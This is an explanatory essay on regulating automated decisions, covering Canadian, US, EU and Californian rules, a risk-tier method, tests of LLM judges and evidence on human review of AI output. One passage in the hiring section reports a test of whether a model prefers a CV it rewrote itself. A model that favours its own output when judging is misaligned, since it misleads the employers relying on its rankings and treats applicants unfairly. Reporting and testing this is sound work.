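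Independent MP Kate Chaney's September bill, the *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, would create a mandatory framework, which she says still doesn't exist more than two years after the Commission's report. A news article on her website reports that the government is unlikely to support the bill because it is still consulting on its own safeguards.

Under a narrower change due on 10 December 2026, the amended Privacy Act will require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies if a computer program uses personal information to make, or contribute substantially to, decisions that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. The privacy regulator has been developing guidance on this kind of transparency, according to LSJ. The duty depends on how much a decision could affect someone, so it will apply to a benefit calculation as well as a discretionary decision.

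### Canada and the United States

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, bases its rules on the stakes of a decision. Before using a system, a department completes a questionnaire. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* lists the topics covered, including effects on people's rights, health and economic interests, how long those effects last and whether the department can reverse them. The answers produce a percentage score, which places the system in one of four impact levels. The system may decide without a person at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher levels.

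Suppose one program adds a $20 charge when a fee arrives late, and another rejects applications for permanent residence that arrive late. Both compare two dates, so under the rule of thumb both would be safe to automate. In Canada, the second would probably get a much higher score because its consequences are serious and hard to undo.

A system gets more points if it will replace human decisions that require judgment or discretion. But this is only one item in a long questionnaire, and a decision that involves no discretion can still reach a high level.

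The score depends on the department's answers. An older version of the instructions, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, directed departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they didn't know an answer. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, where points count in the system's favour, but for questions about harm it lets a department lower the impact level by not finding out. The version of the directive that the Secretariat had online in 2024 partly remedied this by requiring departments to publish the results and update them when the system's functions changed, so outsiders could at least dispute the answers.

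The Office of Management and Budget's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 governs how US federal agencies use AI. It classes AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. This includes decisions that affect access to housing, credit, jobs and government services. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it and give people a way to appeal where appropriate. They had a year to comply or stop using the system, although an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers.

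Much depends on the words "principal basis", because an agency could argue that a risk score is only one of several things its staff consider, even if they nearly always follow the score.

### The high-risk list in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk. These uses are allowed unless another law bans them, but they must meet requirements for things such as accuracy, documentation and human oversight. Some are safety components of regulated products. The others are listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

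Only the specific uses on the list count as high-risk, and whether the criterion is objective doesn't affect what is listed. Software that marks students' work is on the list whether it marks equations or essays. Adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system off the list. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), classification depends on the purpose for which the provider intends the system.

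The Act leaves out some simple programs because it applies only to systems that infer how to produce their outputs. The European Commission notes that not every automated decision-making system meets this definition. A formula written entirely by people, such as dividing a year's income by 26, would probably not count as AI, even though eligibility for public benefits is on the Act's high-risk list. Canada's directive covers rule-based systems too.

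None of the high-risk requirements apply yet. They were due to start for Annex III uses on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The requirements were delayed partly because the technical standards were late. Only one had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note it keeps updated. The Commission's guidelines are still in draft and will not be binding. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the target for the final version.

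### How Article 6(3) brings the assumption back

A system on the Annex III list can still escape the high-risk class. As European Commission's *Article 6* sets out, the exemption is for systems that pose no significant risk of harm, including because they don't materially influence the decision. It applies if the provider intends the system to do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task
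- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- perform a preparatory task for an assessment

The European Commission's draft guidelines use a visa office as an example. Software could be exempt if it converts scanned documents into text, files them under headings such as "travel itinerary" and marks exact duplicates. It would lose the exemption if it labelled documents "useful" or "less useful", which the Commission regards as a value judgment. A tool could count as preparatory if it shows an official the relevant legal provisions, but not if it recommends an outcome for the case.

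The exemption for procedural tasks applies the rule of thumb to the parts of a decision. Clerical work with a checkable answer can be automated with few safeguards, but evaluation needs more. The exemption is narrower than the rule of thumb, though. A system that ranks visa applicants by a fully checkable formula would still not qualify as procedural, because the ranking influences who gets the visa.

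One of the Commission's own examples shows the weakness of the idea. Software that detects incomplete forms and starts returning them to applicants could count as a narrow procedural task. Completeness is about as objective as a criterion can be, yet a program that wrongly returns a benefit application could delay the first payment by weeks, and the applicant might miss a deadline without anyone having considered the claim. The guidelines include no separate assessment of harm once a system meets one of the four conditions. However, they require the conditions to be read narrowly, and a lawyer could argue that a wrongly returned form has materially influenced the outcome.

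Systems that profile people never qualify for the exemption. Profiling here means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their work performance, health, reliability or likely behaviour. Sorting people by age or height alone is not necessarily profiling. Software that checks a company's hiring decisions for inconsistencies might qualify for the exemption, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

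The profiling exception has little to do with subjectivity. Whether a borrower repays a loan is a recorded fact, and a formula may well predict it better than a loan officer, but a system that scores individual borrowers is still classed as high-risk. This doesn't conflict with the research favouring formulas, because the Act doesn't reserve the prediction for a person and lets the lender keep using the formula under safeguards.

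Providers decide for themselves whether their system is exempt. They must record their reasoning and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment. The 2026 amendments shortened the registration form but left the four conditions and the profiling exception unchanged.

### Denials of medical care in California

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, regulates software that health insurers use to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. An AI tool may not deny, delay or change care on those grounds. A licensed physician or another qualified clinician must decide, after considering the patient's history and circumstances and the recommendation of whoever requested the treatment.

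The explicit ban covers only decisions that go against the patient. Whether software may approve care automatically is less clear, because the law also reserves determinations of medical necessity in general for clinicians. Approvals and refusals apply the same criterion, so subjectivity can't justify treating them differently, but their consequences can. If software wrongly approves a scan, the insurer pays for it and has a reason to look for the mistake. If it wrongly refuses the scan, the insurer saves money, and the patient may give up without appealing.

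A rule that allows automated acceptances but not automated refusals works less well where places are limited. If a hospital programme has room for only 100 patients, accepting one person means refusing another, so automating the acceptances would automate the refusals as well.

### When a person signs off

Most of these rules involve a human decision-maker somewhere, but having one has very different legal effects.

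| Rule | Main test | If a person makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 35a | Discretion | The section no longer applies |
| Australian guidance of 2004 | Discretion | A computer may assist, even with discretionary decisions |
| Canada's directive | Stakes | It still applies, and the two highest levels require such a person |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Stakes | It still applies if the AI's output is a principal basis |
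| EU AI Act | Listed uses | The system stays high-risk unless Article 6(3) exempts it |
| California, SB 1120 | Denials | The insurer may deny care |

The discretion tests are the easiest to satisfy on paper. If an authority has an official approve a machine's recommendation, the decision no longer counts as fully automated. Canada avoids this because its directive also covers systems that only assist an officer, as the government's guide explains. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed a similar gap in data protection law by holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

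SB 1120 is exposed to the same problem. In 2023, before the law existed, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used software to help deny more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. If the figure is right, a doctor's signature alone gave those patients very little protection. The Californian law specifies what the clinician must consider, which nobody can do in 1.2 seconds, but a regulator would need records of the reviews to check whether clinicians had considered it.

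### Reasons that don't depend on accuracy

Lawmakers might reserve discretion for human officials even if machines were more accurate, partly because those affected may have a right to individual consideration. When a legislature writes that an official "may" do something, it leaves room for exceptions it could not list. British and Australian courts let officials adopt a general policy for such decisions, but not apply it so rigidly that they refuse to consider an unusual case. For example, an agency may have the power to suspend a benefit after a missed appointment, and a claimant may have missed hers because of her father's funeral. If a program suspends the benefit after every missed appointment, its designer has in effect exercised the official's discretion in advance and left no room for exceptions.

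The claimant wants somebody to decide whether the suspension is fair, not to predict more accurately whether she will attend next time. This differs from Allport's old complaint that statistics can't apply to an individual, which was about prediction.

The argument was stronger when software could not understand an explanation like hers. A language model can, so defenders of human discretion now have to explain why a person should decide even if the model would weigh the explanation sensibly. They usually answer that the legislature gave the power to an official, and that the agency has no right to pass it to a machine unless the legislature has authorised that too. This is a good reason to require legislation first, as section 35a does, but it isn't a reason for the legislature to refuse permission.

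Accountability is a more lasting reason to reserve decisions for people. An official's superior can demand an explanation, overrule her or dismiss her, and a minister answers to parliament for the department. When software decides, the agency can blame the supplier, who can reply that the agency chose the settings. But an agency can make a named person answerable for everything a system does without having that person judge each case. Accountability is therefore a stronger argument for assigning clear responsibility for automated decisions than for banning them.

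People also have a right to be heard, which usually means a chance to respond before an authority decides against them. A hearing can improve accuracy, because the person may know something that isn't in the file. But many people would think a family facing eviction deserves a hearing even if it were certain not to change the result.

Laws differ on whether people have a right to be heard when a decision is automated. Where EU data protection law allows a fully automated decision with serious effects, the person can generally ask for human intervention and contest the result. German administrative law lets an authority skip an otherwise required hearing when it issues decisions by automatic means, but the authority must still consider relevant facts that the person reports and the automated procedure would miss.

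### The objection from inconsistency

The main objection to reserving discretion for people is that they use it inconsistently. Fairness also requires treating like cases alike, and people often fail to do this. The 47 judges, for example, recommended very different sentences for the same burglary. A defendant who gets a severe judge receives individual consideration, but much of his sentence is due to luck.

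The judges in the sentencing survey all read the same case, so individual circumstances can't explain why their sentences differed. Defenders of discretion can reply that in ordinary caseloads, where the cases differ, outcomes should vary if officials pay attention to those circumstances. An agency can measure how inconsistent its own officials are by running a noise audit.

The objection weakens the claim that human discretion gives people fair individual treatment much more than it weakens the arguments from accountability and the right to be heard. An agency could let a program make a consistent first decision and have a person hear anyone who objects. But people who don't understand the decision or can't face the paperwork may never object, and the program's decision would then stand. If an automated policy on missed appointments were too harsh, it would be equally harsh to every claimant,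 whereas at least some officials would have been lenient.

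## How should an organisation sort its uses of AI by risk?

An automated policy applies to every case, so an organisation that compares its uses of AI has to count cases as well as errors. A rough estimate multiplies four numbers:

expected harm = cases × error rate × share of errors never corrected × harm per error

The table applies this to two invented systems. One checks benefit claims against an income limit, which is an objective criterion. The other scores students' writing, which is a subjective judgment, and students can easily appeal their scores.

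| | Benefits check | Writing score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases a year | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Error rate | 1% | 15% |
| Errors | 10,000 | 1,500 |
| Share never corrected | 80% | 10% |
| Lasting errors | 8,000 | 150 |
| Harm per lasting error | $300 | $300 |
| Expected harm | $2,400,000 | $45,000 |

The writing score's error rate is 15 times as high, but the benefits check does about 53 times as much harm in total. Most of that gap comes from volume, since the benefits check handles 100 times as many cases. Its errors are also eight times as likely to last. Per case, the writing score does worse, with 1.5% of scores ending in a lasting error compared with 0.8% of benefit claims.

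The result also depends on each error causing equal harm. If university places depended on the writing score, and losing a place cost a student more than $16,000, the writing score would cause more total harm than the benefits check. The 10% figure assumes that students appeal. If 90% of the wrong scores stood, the benefits check would cause only about six times as much harm. The 15% figure depends on whose marks count as correct.

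This estimate isn't enough to decide whether to automate, because that depends on the alternative. If staff would get 3% of the benefit claims wrong and the same share of errors were corrected, going back to staff would triple the harm. The estimate is more useful for deciding where to put safeguards. Halving the share of benefits errors that go uncorrected would prevent 4,000 lasting errors a year, while eliminating all errors in writing scores would prevent 150.

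### Six questions about each use

An organisation rarely knows these numbers when it plans a system, but it can ask questions that bear on them.

| Question | Worrying answer | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| How bad is an error, and can anyone reverse it? | Someone loses income, treatment or liberty | Delay the effect until the person has had a chance to respond |
| Who would notice an error? | Only the person it hurts, or nobody | Send reasons with each decision, and audit a random sample |
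| Does an independent check exist? | No, or it relies on the same data as the system | Collect separate evidence for a sample of cases |
| Is the measure a proxy? | Yes | Compare it with what it stands for, group by group |
| Does anyone gain by gaming it? | Yes | Try to fool the system before launch, and keep some checks secret |
| Do competent people disagree? | Yes | Show the range of views, or offer an appeal to another person |

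More severe errors do more harm, and the share of errors that are never corrected depends largely on whether anyone would notice them. The measured error rate can't be trusted when there is no check, when the check relies on a proxy, or when there is a reason to cheat. Where people disagree about the right verdict, they would count different verdicts as errors.

An organisation can sort its uses of AI partly by who bears the burden of a mistake. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) classifies six American welfare systems partly by whether a false alarm burdens the state or the recipient, and by how often human reviewers reject the system's output. Any agency can record both. The most worrying systems are those where a false alarm harms the recipient and reviewers almost never reject the output.

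Disagreement about the right answer is not enough reason to ban AI from a task, because the people who would replace it disagree too. A moderation tool could instead report that about three in five people would find a post offensive, and a school could let students ask for a second marker. If the consequences are severe, though, showing how opinions differ isn't enough, and someone with the authority has to set the standard in advance.

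The organisation can then assign each use to a risk tier based on the answers. Uses in the same tier must meet the same safeguards. One simple rule is based on severity and detection. A use is low-risk if its errors are minor and the people affected can see and correct them. It is high-risk if its errors are serious and either hard to reverse or easy to miss. All other uses are medium-risk, and a use that handles a very large number of cases moves up a tier. The other four answers determine which extra safeguards a use needs. Adding up points for all six answers would be a mistake, because a good answer on gaming could then offset an irreversible harm. The law may require stricter treatment than this rule.

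### Testing before use

An organisation may need a larger sample of local cases, labelled by people who know the work, than it expects. A system that makes no errors on 100 cases could still have a true error rate as high as 3%, or 30,000 errors in a million cases. Ruling out an error rate above 1% takes about 300 cases with no errors. Small groups need extra cases, because if a group makes up a tenth of a sample of 100, the system could get all ten of its cases right and still have an error rate of 26% for that group.

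An organisation should calculate separate error rates for wrong acceptances and wrong refusals, because they hurt different people. Reliability statistics that are calculated without the correct answers are a poor substitute. Zhu calculated one of these statistics for a judge that made mistakes and again for the correct verdicts, and got 0.52 both times.

An automated judge's scores can correlate strongly with people's scores even when the judge is too harsh. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that scores every answer about 0.3 points too low. Its correlation with people is 0.95, but its kappa is only 0.45.

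Where people's opinions are the only standard, the organisation can test whether a model is an acceptable replacement for one of them. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure that needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 cases:

1. Set one person aside, and compare that person's labels and the model's with those of the remaining people.
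2. Count how often the model matches the remaining people at least as well as the person does, and how often the person matches them at least as well as the model.
3. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus a margin. The margin is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for other trained people and 0.1 for crowd workers.
4. Repeat this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

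Suppose an expert agrees with the other experts better than the model does on 20 of 100 cases, the model does better on 15, and they tie on 65. The model then does at least as well on 80% of cases and the expert on 85%. If the test lets the model trail the expert by a margin of 0.2, the model passes (p ≈ 0.007) despite doing slightly worse, but it fails with a margin of 0.1 (p ≈ 0.20). The margin is larger for experts because they cost more, so passing means the model is good enough for the price. An organisation should choose a smaller margin where errors are serious.

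Each criterion needs its own test. When Calderon and colleagues had models rate images of skin lesions, the models passed on colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. A model can also pass without judging well. Experts who rated whether summaries were consistent with their sources gave the top score 89% of the time. The small model Mistral 7B passed on this criterion because it also gave mostly top scores, but its correlation with the experts across all four criteria was just 0.12.

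The original test requires the same people to label every case. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels per case, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether Krippendorff's alpha falls by more than a set margin. The default margin allows disagreement to rise by a tenth. For example, if the human labels have an alpha of 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so alpha may fall by 0.04.

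Even with the best prompt for each model, only 95 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed. Human agreement didn't decide the outcome. Every model passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, where human agreement (alpha) was 0.72, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness, where it was 0.90. Four models passed on the safety of chatbot replies, where it was 0.20. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when alpha is below 0.2, because even random answers can start to pass below 0.1.

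Results by subgroup also matter. The people who rated the chatbot replies belonged to 13 overlapping groups defined by age, education, gender and race. When Omar and colleagues required a model to pass within every group, only one of the four models that had passed overall still passed. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

Neither version of the test can find mistakes that the model and the people both make, so an organisation should rely first on an independent check wherever a use has one.

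### A judge that passed on one kind of answer and failed on another

Test cases also have to include every kind of work the system will judge. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM judges on German law exams, in which the writer applies statutes to an invented dispute. It used 45 answers, three for each of 15 tasks. For each task, a person working alone wrote one answer, a person using AI wrote another and a language model wrote the third. Three reviewers graded each answer without knowing who had written it. The task's author, who did know, also graded it. The three reviewers' highest and lowest grades for an answer differed by an average of 24 points out of 100.

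The main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, had a kappa of 0.60 with the reviewers on whether an answer should pass. Nagl and colleagues also applied a version of the alternative annotator test, with the task author's grade as the standard. The judge won against three of the five reviewers on human-written answers, which was enough to pass the test, but against none of them on machine-written answers. The other five judges also did worse on machine-written answers.

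The study is small. Each reviewer graded between 7 and 21 answers, and the 95% confidence interval for the main judge's winning rate ran from 0.15 to 0.95. Only 15 answers were machine-written, and a smaller sample makes the test harder to pass, which may explain part of the failure. The judge's correlation with the reviewers was also lower on machine-written answers (0.64 versus 0.76), but with so few answers that could be chance.

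In school mathematics, by contrast, the models marked machine-written solutions more accurately than students' work. An organisation therefore can't assume that it is safe to test on only one kind of writing. A law school that expects some students to submit AI-written answers would need both kinds in its sample.

### Does human review catch the errors?

Many organisations rely on a person to check the machine's output. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, a difference measured in standard deviations) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

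Whether combining people and AI helped depended on which was more accurate alone. In one experiment, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI. If so, human review works worst where the AI is more accurate than its reviewers, and that greater accuracy is often the reason an organisation wanted to use AI.

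Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern in 420 newer papers on generative AI. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, though this comparison was exploratory. These averages measure overall performance, so a reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy could still be worth having if they catch the rare catastrophic error.

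Base rates explain part of the problem. Suppose reviewers check all one million decisions in the benefits check, catch half of the 10,000 errors and mistakenly change 2% of the correct decisions. They would fix 5,000 errors and create 19,800 new ones. On the writing score, equally skilled reviewers would fix 750 errors and create 170. When a system is right 99% of the time, people should review the cases where errors are concentrated, such as those where a claimant objects or two records conflict.

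Reviewers may also catch far fewer than half of the errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong, so the figures may not apply to a real hospital.

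Some evidence from practice is more reassuring. In a trial described in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This suggests the doctors weren't copying the chatbot, but it doesn't show that they would have caught its mistakes. Judges don't simply defer to algorithms either. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of algorithms in court, reports an experiment in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and another study in which some judges outperformed an algorithm.

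The harder problem is choosing the right recommendations to override. According to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), Sele and Chugunova found that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in on its least accurate recommendations. A reviewer's confidence is not a useful signal either. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes research by Shaw and Nave in which consulting an AI made people more confident even when it led them to wrong answers.

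People may also correct fewer of an AI's mistakes when each correction takes extra work, as they did in an experiment with 2,784 participants cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Some workplaces may require that extra work. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a civil-society worker worries that caseworkers who depart from a recommendation from the decision tool Avola may have to justify their decision in writing, under time pressure and with quality-assurance staff checking.

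Organisations can make reviewers less likely to approve the machine's answers without checking them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends having reviewers judge the case before they see the machine's answer, asking for their reasons whether they agree or disagree, giving them enough time, and auditing a sample of agreements. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that deciding first reduces over-reliance, and that explanations help only when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task. An organisation can also add cases with known errors to the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch one in ten, the organisation should assume that nine-tenths of the machine's errors go uncorrected.

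### Four uses compared

The table applies the six questions to four hypothetical uses.

| | Checking benefit claims against income records | Ranking job applicants by CV | Choosing which chatbot answers to surgical patients a doctor reads first | Scoring practice essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from an error | Lost income | Lost job opportunity, rarely reversible | Dangerous advice found hours later | Misleading feedback |
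| Who would notice | The claimant, who may lack proof | Probably nobody | The doctor, who reads every answer that day | The student or teacher |
| Independent check | Payslips | Job performance, but only for those hired | Doctors' own ratings | None, only other teachers' marks |
| Proxy | Yes, if the records cover a different period | Yes, for ability to do the job | Yes, for danger to the patient | Partly, for writing skill |
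| Gain from gaming | Some | Large | Little | Little |
| Disagreement | Low | High | Moderate | High |
| Risk tier | High | High | Medium | Low |
| Main safeguards | No cut before the claimant can reply; audits against payslips | Random interviews of low-ranked applicants; results by group | Known dangerous answers added as a test | A range of marks; a teacher on request |

The most objective of these uses is in the highest risk tier, and one of the most subjective is in the lowest. But reversing the rule of thumb would be just as wrong, because ranking applicants is both subjective and high-risk.

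Hiring is the hardest of the four to monitor. Interviewing a few low-ranked applicants at random gives the firm some evidence about people it would otherwise reject unseen. Having a recruiter sign off the ranking may add little. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a better AI read CVs less carefully and performed worse than those with a deliberately imperfect one. Applicants can also use AI to write their CVs. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) describes a test an employer could copy, in which a model rewrites a CV without changing the candidate's history and is then checked for whether it prefers its own version.

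For the surgical chatbot, *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports that an LLM judge's ratings of answers to patients' questions were close to physicians' ratings. The paper limits that finding to the task it studied and presents the judge as an aid to human review. The chatbot belongs in the medium tier only if a doctor reads every answer. If doctors later read only the answers the judge flagged, the chatbot would move to the top tier, because nobody would notice the dangerous answers the judge missed.

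The essay scorer would also move to a higher tier if a school began using its scores to decide who graduates, even with the same model and rubric. Because the tier depends on how the software is used, an organisation has to sort a use again when its consequences or volume change.
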